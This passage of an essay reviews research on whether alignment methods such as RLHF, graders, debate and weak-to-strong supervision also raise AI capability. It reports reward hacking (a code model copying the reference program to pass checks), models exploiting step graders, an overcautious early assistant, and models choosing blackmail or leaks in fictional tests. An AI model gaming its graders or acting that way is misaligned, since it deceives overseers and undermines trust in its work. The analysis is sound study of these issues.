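Some of the gains in measured performance were also goals of the alignment training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, raters found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

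### Larger models gained more

A few weeks later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported experiments at Anthropic with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion weights. In some conversations, raters chose the more helpful answer. In others, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and marked the more harmful answer, so that training could steer the model away from such answers.

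Bai and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the scores of small models, in some cases severely, but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion weights. When the prompt did contain examples, the two large models did about as well after RLHF as before. One would expect this if RLHF had mainly taught the large models to understand what a question was asking for, since worked examples supply the same information.

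They warned that research on small models alone could give the wrong idea about large ones. During a hold, a technique that seems unlikely to breach the limit when tried on a small test model might still raise the strongest model's score. But the trend may instead come from the training data, which suited the largest models best because nearly all the comparisons involved answers from 52-billion-weight models.

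Bai and colleagues also applied the same training to models that had already learned to write Python. The raters' conversations contained hardly any code, yet the larger models solved more programming problems afterwards. The 52-billion-weight model improved whether it had one attempt per problem or as many as 100. In the mathematics training that Yue and colleagues studied, by contrast, the untrained models did better than the trained ones once they had enough attempts. The gains Bai and colleagues found were modest, though, and prompting the original code model with a few examples of code worked slightly better.

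Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had almost no effect on GPT-4's exam scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

### Why usefulness rose so much

Like other pretrained models, GPT-3 often continued a request instead of answering it. Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced a set of multiple-choice options, although it answered the question on about half of its attempts.

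In both cases, GPT-3 probably had most of the ability it needed, and RLHF directed that ability at the user's request. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, describes the process as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI argued that the training taught the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining.

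RLHF involves little training compared with pretraining, which suggests that it mainly draws out abilities the model already has. Experiments are better evidence for this, because even a small amount of training can have a large effect on what a model does. Prompting alone recovered part of InstructGPT's advantage and all of the gain in programming that Bai and colleagues found. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages, such as French, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. RLHF probably taught the model a general habit of treating the prompt as a request, which it then applied to languages it knew from pretraining.

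Bai and colleagues found that, for much of RLHF training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They argued mathematically that this should happen while the changes to the model remain small. They conjectured that RLHF in this range might be selecting among behaviours the model already had, much as one could by sampling many answers and keeping the best.

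Raters' preferences also reflect both real and apparent improvements. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. They cite an experiment in which people checking summaries for errors missed more than half of the critical ones, even with unlimited time. They also note that RLHF can make models sound confident when they are wrong. Some of InstructGPT's 85% preference rate may therefore reflect a style that raters liked. Such a gain would count as usefulness, at least until customers noticed the mistakes, but it would not raise the model's score on a test with an answer key.

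The commercial adoption of RLHF suggests that developers valued it mainly for making models more useful. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its API customers in January 2022, calling this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the leading companies adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete, and probably not out of concern about catastrophic risk. A commenter on that essay objects that the benefit depends on what raters reward, and thinks models would become even more capable if raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm.

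Evidence from Anthropic partly supports the objection. An early version of its assistant had learned to avoid harm so thoroughly that it recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, which made it much less useful. Reward models trained only to recognise harmless answers did worse than chance at recognising helpful ones. So the gains in usefulness came largely from training models to help, and training them to avoid harm sometimes reduced those gains. Premise 2 is therefore too broad if it treats all uses of RLHF alike. But the models became more useful by learning to do what users intended, which is a central part of alignment.

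### From human raters to automatic checks

RLHF soon changed, mainly as researchers replaced the human raters. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic used an AI model to judge which answers were less harmful, but they still started from a helpful model trained with ordinary RLHF. A larger change was to drop the learned judge wherever a program could check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training a family of open models, named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

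Tulu 3's training ended with a small stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which followed training on human preferences and used about 10,000 prompts to improve skills such as mathematics. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this stage as a precursor to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, and notes that by 2026 leading models like ChatGPT and Claude were trained in many rounds.

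Automatic checks are popular because they take little compute, give consistent results, and are harder for a model to exploit. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) says developers switched from reward models to prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good. But a program can't check whether advice is wise or a story is moving. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers still need learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness. Another option is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one before combining the results into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single correct answer, though the method depends heavily on the quality of the model that does the checking.

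The newer method takes much of its design directly from RLHF. *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking program. The objective in *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, still subtracts β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The algorithm has changed more. Stiennon, Ouyang and Bai and their colleagues all used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which usually needs an additional network to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which instead compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) says the newer method removes reward model training but keeps the KL penalty and can use either algorithm.

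Training with automatically checked rewards grew out of both RLHF and other work. PPO was a general reinforcement learning algorithm before anyone used it on chatbots. Researchers had also trained language models to raise automatic scores such as ROUGE before Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries. *Tulu 3* compares its method with earlier work in which models learned from their own correct solutions or from the results of running their code. Developers would probably have arrived at automatically checked rewards without RLHF, though perhaps later. The length of any delay affects estimates of whether alignment research sped up AI as a whole.

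The reinforcement learning behind o1 and o3 was mostly not alignment training, so its large performance gains do not directly support premise 2. They do show how much the same training system can improve performance with a different grader. A developer that kept its RLHF system running for alignment research during a hold could use most of the same code to train a model in programming or hacking.

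## Why better graders and scalable oversight also improve performance

RLHF works only as long as raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Models now write proofs and programs that most people would struggle to check, so alignment researchers work on scalable oversight, which means helping people, or weaker models, judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. Developers would badly need this research during a hold, because they cannot correct a model if they cannot tell when it has failed to do what people wanted.

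Most of these methods also raise performance, because training and selection can only favour good work that the grader recognises. Suppose a model writes ten proofs and one is correct. If the grader cannot tell them apart, the correct proof is no more likely than the others to reach the user or to earn a reward in training. A grader that picks out the correct proof solves both problems, whether its builders wanted a safer model or a more skilled one.

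### Choosing among attempts

A better grader can improve a model's performance without further training. In best-of-N selection, the model makes N attempts at a problem and the developer submits the one that the grader scores highest. If the model solves the problem one time in five and its attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With a perfect grader, the developer therefore submits a right answer about 89% of the time, compared with 20% for a single attempt.

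Neither a hold that only restricted training nor a limit on pretraining loss would prevent this gain. A limit on pass@k would already account for it, because pass@k in effect assumes a perfect grader. A limit on one-attempt scores would miss it unless evaluators tested the model and its grader as a single system.

Real graders make mistakes. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and its grader accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The developer submits one of the accepted answers at random. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of submitting a right answer after N attempts is

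S = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

Here s is the chance that the grader accepts any given attempt, so the part in brackets is the chance that it accepts at least one of them. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted answers that are right. Extra attempts do nothing to that share, so it sets a ceiling on success. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the formula gives these results:

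| Grader accepts right answers | Grader accepts wrong answers | Success with 10 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 89% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 66% | 69% |
| 90% | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 14% | 14% |

The model produces four wrong answers for every right one, so even a grader that passes only a tenth of the wrong ones does much worse than a perfect grader. Selecting answers with a grader that accepts right and wrong ones equally often is no better than making a single attempt, and using one that accepts wrong answers more often is worse.

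Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained GPT-3 models to grade solutions to school mathematics problems, then submitted the highest-scoring of 100 attempts. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But when they gave a 6-billion-parameter model more than 400 attempts per problem, its accuracy began to fall. They suggest that a longer search is more likely to turn up a wrong solution that the grader scores highly.

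Selection also helps less when a model keeps failing on the same problems, because a grader can't select a right answer that the model never produced. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. Using the model's success rates on individual problems, Iyengar calculates that at least one of ten attempts would succeed 61% of the time. The figure would be 96% if every problem were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

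Wrong answers that pass a grader also reduce the benefit of retrying. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry programming problems until a solution passed the benchmark's tests, then checked that solution with a much more thorough set. Weaker models more often passed the first tests with code that failed the second. As a result, many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they tried. When the researchers subtracted points for faulty code that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they ignored the compute used by extra attempts. This limits how much developers could gain during a hold by adding better selection to a weak model.

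Reinforcement learning against a grader behaves much like best-of-N selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the two methods, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. The imperfect reward model's score was related to the gold-standard score in a similar way under both methods. Optimizing too hard against the imperfect model eventually lowered the gold-standard score, just as it had made Stiennon and colleagues' summaries worse.

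How much a developer can gain depends on how much the grader has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is how far the trained model may drift from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. If K is the smaller term, a better grader does not help until the developer allows more drift. If ln M is smaller, more drift does not help, and the developer needs more comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would then raise the gain by about 22%. So improving a grader just by collecting more of the same data brings steadily smaller returns. Methods that make each judgement more accurate could do better.

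### Grading each step

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by making two errors that cancel out. A grader trained only on final answers learns to rate such solutions as correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) instead paid people to label individual steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. They collected about 800,000 labels on solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and used them to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct.

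Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Step labels also make the grader easier to train, because they mark where a failed solution went wrong.

Lightman and colleagues used the step grader only to choose among a model's attempted solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The grader's choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH. They also tested it on more than 200 questions from science and mathematics exams that came out after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected, with 100 attempts at each. Its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The step grader regularly found correct solutions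 to problems that the model solved on only a few percent of its attempts.

All of these figures measure capability. The case for safety was an argument that rewarding steps people endorse should produce reasoning people can follow, and should reduce a model's incentive to seek a high score by any route. Lightman and colleagues concluded that the method had a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer technique also performed better, but they didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

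Step graders were less useful as a direct source of reward. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped them early in its work on the reasoning model R1 because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning or tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and because models learned to exploit the grader. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly describes step graders as helpful for working out which parts of an attempt deserve credit during training, but risky as the main source of reward.

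Researchers have since looked for step checks that need fewer human labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programs that check individual steps, which works when software can test the step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a grader only for predicting whether the final result is right. The grader reasons through the solution before it answers, and spotting a faulty step makes the result easier to predict, so the grader also gets better at checking steps.

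*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) shows most clearly how a better grader can raise capability. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so the grader has to read the argument. DeepSeek trained a model to find faults in proofs and added a check that the faults were real, since graders often invent them. It then rewarded a proof-writing model for work that the grader approved and for fixing its own mistakes before submitting. As the proofs became harder to check, DeepSeek spent more computing power on grading them and used the resulting labels to improve the grader. The grader and the writer improved in turn, and the final model did well in competition mathematics. DeepSeek wanted better mathematics, but researchers in scalable oversight also want a grader that finds faults in proofs without human labels.

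### Written critiques and graders that reason

A written critique can tell a rater what is wrong with an answer, which a score doesn't do. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to write comments on code for the people who supply RLHF ratings. Contractors at OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors had planted the bugs, they knew what a good critique should mention.

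CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also invented problems more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone and caught a similar number of real bugs.

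The critic also helped outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters did this for such answers only 6% of the time.

This is a gain in oversight, and McAleese and colleagues stress that scalable oversight aims to improve the human judge, not the model under review. But finding bugs is itself a valuable skill. They roughly extrapolated that matching CriticGPT's detection of planted bugs without the special training would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining compute. Under a hold that limited code review scores, that gain would count toward the limit. They also noted that attackers could use strong bug detection to find security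 holes, but they did not think CriticGPT was good enough in 2024 to change much.

It is less certain that the critic would lead to a better programming model. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs in the training data would produce one, because testing this was too expensive. They note that the assumption could be wrong, because a critic can remove some human biases from the ratings but add consistent new ones, which training would then reinforce.

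By 2025 many reward models included critiques. An ordinary reward model outputs only a score, which is the same each time it grades the same answer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes reward models that write a critique and then derive the score from it. Developers can use more compute to sample several critiques of the same answer and combine their scores, which can make the grade more accurate. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) takes a similar approach. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), such models reason about criteria like helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness before choosing between two answers, and learn to do so from rewards for agreeing with human judgements. Because one grader can judge both safety and usefulness, improving how it reasons will probably help with both.

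Asking for more judgements can also make selection worse. Suppose a language model accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones when it judges each answer once, but 85% and 40% when it takes a majority vote over many judgements. If a fifth of the answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right, which sets the ceiling on selection, falls from 40% to 35%. Iyengar shows that the ceiling falls whenever voting multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong answers by more than the rate for right ones. Real judges met that condition on a set of MATH problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. About a third of the wrong answers to the MATH problems fooled at least six of eight judges, and voting doesn't correct errors that most judges share.

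### Written principles and rubrics

*Constitutional AI* applied AI grading directly to safety. The researchers started with a helpful model, gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and had it criticise and rewrite its answers according to one of 16 short principles. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. This model produced pairs of answers, and another model chose the less harmful of each pair, again following a principle. The researchers used about 183,000 of these choices and 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness to train the reward model for a final round of reinforcement learning.

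The resulting models were less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human ratings of harm. They were also almost never evasive and explained their objections instead, unlike Anthropic's earlier assistant, whose raters had rewarded evasive answers. So the main gain was in safety, though the models were also somewhat more useful because they avoided this side effect of earlier safety training. Too much training made the models worse, as with any imperfect grader. Over-trained models became harsh, or told people who had asked about terrorism or racism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

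Larger models in this work were also better at identifying the less harmful answer when grading, and reasoning step by step before choosing helped them further. A hold that kept models at a fixed level would therefore limit how much their AI graders could improve through greater size. Researchers would have to improve the graders with better principles, better training or more time to reason.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also uses written criteria, with a separate weighted list for each prompt. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 1 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria would earn 6 of the 9 points. Checking a mathematics problem against a known answer is equivalent to using a rubric with one item.

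The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes ways to use rubrics alongside checkable answers. One group of researchers got better results from the combination than from either alone. Another used rubrics in mathematics to penalise unsound reasoning that checking the final answer would have missed. The improvement depends on the rubric's items. The ambulance item makes a medical assistant both safer and more useful, while an item that penalises insulting language might have no effect on its diagnoses.

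### Debate

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Researchers hope that each debater will expose its opponent's false claims, and that the judge can follow the explanation of an error even if they couldn't have found it alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Over three rounds, each debater defended one of two answers, and a tool checked whether its quotations came from the text. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

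| How the judge got information | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. This made judges more accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer. In consultancy, more persuasive models made judges less accurate, because no opponent pointed out their errors.

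Debate improved oversight here without giving the system any reading ability that its models lacked, since the model judge answered about 92% of the questions correctly when it could read the story itself. The researchers did not train the debaters either. If a developer used judges' verdicts as rewards on questions without an answer key, debate would become another way to build a better grader, and performance on those questions should rise. This training would also reward models for becoming more persuasive, which the people enforcing a hold might well want to limit. The experiment provides little evidence about judges who have all the information but cannot understand it, which is the harder case when judging very capable models.

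*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained models in a related contest. "Sneaky" models wrote wrong solutions designed to fool a grader, helpful models wrote correct ones, and the grader learned from both. Over successive rounds, this training made the grader harder to deceive and also better at selecting correct solutions, even when the researchers kept the proportion of correct candidates at one half.

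### Weak supervisors and strong students

Critiques and debate improve the judge. Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the judge as it is and asks whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from flawed supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained it on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

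(student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose a supervisor scores 60% and a stronger student trained on its labels scores 75%. If the student would have scored 90% with correct labels, it has recovered half the gap. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, and it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Results in chess were more mixed, and the smallest supervisors were almost no help. Plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap in predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is what the reward model does in RLHF.

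Burns and colleagues describe this as eliciting knowledge already in the strong model. The measure fits that description because its ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If a task has correct labels, a developer will use them, and weak supervision adds nothing. The method matters for tasks that nobody can label reliably, where it would improve both measured performance and oversight. A model might become better at research that people can't evaluate, or at checking whether another model's code is safe.

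A hold on latent ability would permit such gains in principle, but evaluators would struggle to measure that ability in advance because they would have no correct labels to test it with. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, attributes the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. It also warns against training the student for too long, because the student starts to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw this in their experiments too, so a more accurate supervisor would help even here.

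### Reward hacking

*Kevin* (2025) reports a case of reward hacking from training models to write fast code for graphics chips. Each task came with a slow but correct reference program. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference instead of writing a faster program, or wrote code that would fall back on the reference if its own attempt failed. The grader accepted this code because it produced correct results.

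Training can quickly reinforce such a trick. If three honest attempts score 0 and a fourth that copies the reference scores 1, the average is 0.25, so the update is +0.75 for copying and −0.25 for each honest attempt. If the model can't yet do the task, only the trick earns a reward.

The researchers responded by switching to a stronger model with 32 billion weights, which could succeed without cheating more often. It still cheated sometimes, by speeding up the trivial parts of a program and leaving the slow part alone. The researchers then scored any answer that called the reference library's functions as zero. A developer whose model was already at the limit of a hold could not switch to a stronger one and would have to rely on stricter checks or easier tasks.

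Customers and safety researchers both want fewer hacks. Customers want the code to run faster, as it is supposed to, and safety researchers worry that a model that has learned to fool its grader may do the same when the stakes are higher. The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that when training exploited flaws in a reward model for helpfulness, performance on complex reasoning tasks could get worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that with ordinary best-of-N selection, performance rose and then fell as the number of attempts grew. A more cautious selection rule protected against reward hacking and prevented the fall, so performance kept improving with extra computing power.

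Making a model safer can still lower its measured performance. If a benchmark uses the same weak tests as training, removing hacks lowers the benchmark score. Stroebl and colleagues note that the faulty programs in their own experiment would have looked correct without the second set of tests. Under a limit on measured performance, a developer that removed such hacks might see its model's score drop even though the model's real work had improved. Some hacks, such as confident but wrong answers that nobody checks, also please customers. Removing those would make a model more honest but bring no immediate commercial reward.

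### Where the mechanism stops

Premise 2 is well supported for graders that judge how well a model does a task. Selection with a better grader has repeatedly raised performance, and DeepSeek's work on proofs is good evidence that training with one does too. But graders can judge other things, such as whether a model told the truth about what it did.

Suppose a grader detects dishonest reports perfectly, and a model's honesty on a mathematics problem is unrelated to whether its answer is right. The grader then accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so τ equals f in Iyengar's formula and the success rate stays at p. A model that solves 20% of the problems will still solve 20% of them, however many attempts the grader can choose from. Training on the same grader would make honest reports more common without favouring correct answers.

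The closest experimental evidence concerns harm rather than deception. *Constitutional AI* reports an experiment in which a model repeatedly revised its answers to remove harmful content. With each round of revision, the answers scored higher on a reward model for harmlessness but lower on one for helpfulness.

In practice, honesty and success are often related. A model may invent a test result because its program failed, so rejecting invented results would also remove some bad programs. Detecting a lie can also require knowing the subject. To tell whether a model is bluffing when it calls a proof complete, a grader has to be able to check the proof, and a developer could use that ability to train a model to be better at mathematics. But some lies are easier to catch. A grader can check a model's claim that it ran the tests against a log of its commands without knowing how to program, and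 rewarding the model for reporting this truthfully does not teach it to write code that passes.

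## Which safety work raises capability least, and how that is measured

Premise 3 is that researchers can't solve alignment entirely with work that doesn't change performance, such as checking a model's reports against a log of its commands. If they could, a hold could permit that work and restrict the rest. Judging this premise requires knowing which safety work raises capability least, and that is harder to measure than it sounds.

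### Capability externalities and differential progress

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term capability externality for a gain in general capability that results from safety work. General capability includes accuracy on typical tasks and skill at reasoning and planning. They argue that a more intelligent model avoids more accidents but can also do more harm if someone misuses it or it has bad goals. A method that raises only a safety score is therefore a clearer improvement than one that also raises general capability, because the latter's effect on total risk is unclear.

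Capability research also improves safety scores. Pretraining makes models more accurate and more robust to unusual inputs, and an agent that predicts the world better causes fewer accidents by mistake. Some safety measures would therefore improve as models improved, even if nobody worked on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to improve safety by more than this default amount. The excess is differential progress, which one can write as

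differential progress = ΔS − b × ΔC

where ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC is the change in the capability score, and b is the number of safety points that past models gained for each point of capability.

In an invented example, a new training method raises a model's safety score by 20 points and its capability score by 3. Past models gained 2 safety points for each capability point, so 6 of the 20 points would be expected from the capability gain alone. The other 14 are differential progress. If the method had raised safety by only 6 points, its developer could still have announced a safety improvement, but differential progress would have been zero.

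The 3 capability points would count toward a hold's limit in either case. A method can produce a lot of differential progress and still raise capability to the limit, so the people running a hold would need to know the capability gain, ΔC, as well as the final result.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on both safety and capability. Their example is anomaly detection, or detecting inputs unlike the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it with almost no change in accuracy.

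### The Safetywashing study

The answer in the invented example depends heavily on b. If past models had gained 6 safety points per capability point instead of 2, differential progress would have fallen from 14 points to 2. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024; senior author Hendrycks) was the largest early attempt to measure how safety scores vary with capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

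They collected scores for 26 chat models and 27 base models, meaning models that had only been through pretraining. All were open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 180 billion weights. They built a capability score in three steps:

1. They took each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominated because of its units.
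3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores along which the models differ most. That sum is the capability score.

This one number captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, this is

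ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come in the same order on both lists, except that two neighbours have swapped places. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability is hard to tell apart from them. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.4 low. The table shows some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer. The calibration row uses accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in place of the capability score.

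| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions correctly | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
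| Calibration error | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| GCG | Resists harmful requests disguised with an optimised string of text | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Commits few ethical violations in text-based games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half the safety benchmarks in the study rose strongly with capability. Scores on WMDP fell, but that is almost true by definition, because WMDP tests knowledge and gives a higher safety score for fewer correct answers. The fall on sycophancy is more informative, since the test doesn't require more capable models to do worse.

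Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves often don't. For example, a model can know that lying is wrong and still lie. But they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because they found plausible verbal arguments for and against almost every research area, and these arguments predicted the correlations poorly.

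GPQA and QuALITY are in the table because researchers use them in scalable oversight experiments. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of that field is really capability research. Their figures support a narrower claim, that tests which score oversight by final-answer accuracy can't distinguish better oversight from a more capable model.

### How the choice of metric changes the answer

Calibration shows how much can depend on the scoring rule. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. For a model that attaches confidence c to its chosen answer and is right a fraction a(c) of the time at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

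average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c))

The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09. In Ren and colleagues' data, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

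The Brier score can still work well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, if accuracy stays the same. The study as a whole is limited because a correlation across models does not show what a given technique does to one model. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability across models, but a developer might raise one model's score by teaching it to admit ignorance, without changing its mathematical ability. A technique for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests) could damage or improve a model's reasoning, whatever the correlation between jailbreak resistance and reasoning across models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, makes the related point that a benchmark may be useful for detecting the effect of an intervention even if it is a poor label for a broad capability.

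A correlation also leaves out the size of the effect. Two safety benchmarks could each have a correlation of 0.9 with capability, while scores from the weakest to the strongest model rise from 50 to 52 on one and from 50 to 90 on the other. Only the second benchmark would let a developer pass off a large capability gain as a large safety gain. In a discussion of the study on *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a commenter argued that the slope of the line is what matters for safetywashing. One of the study's authors replied that they had used correlations mainly to have one standard measure for every benchmark. The formula for differential progress also uses the slope, as b.

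### Later checks

The models in the Safetywashing study date from 2024 or earlier. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using MMLU and GPQA to measure capability. More capable models did better at customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models). When the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, though the change could be due to chance.

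The correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations for all three of their jailbreak tests. The two studies used different attacks, so they are not directly comparable, but they likely differ because developers of strong models put more effort into refusals after 2024. If so, the correlations partly reflect what developers chose to train, and would change if a hold changed those choices.

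Models of similar capability from different companies had quite different safety scores. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions, while OpenAI's more capable o3-mini did so in 1%. At some companies the more capable models were safer, at others they were less safe, and the relation averaged close to zero. This is evidence against the idea that safety necessarily rises or falls with capability.

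Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. Across seven models, they found a strong trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 when they used 18 models.

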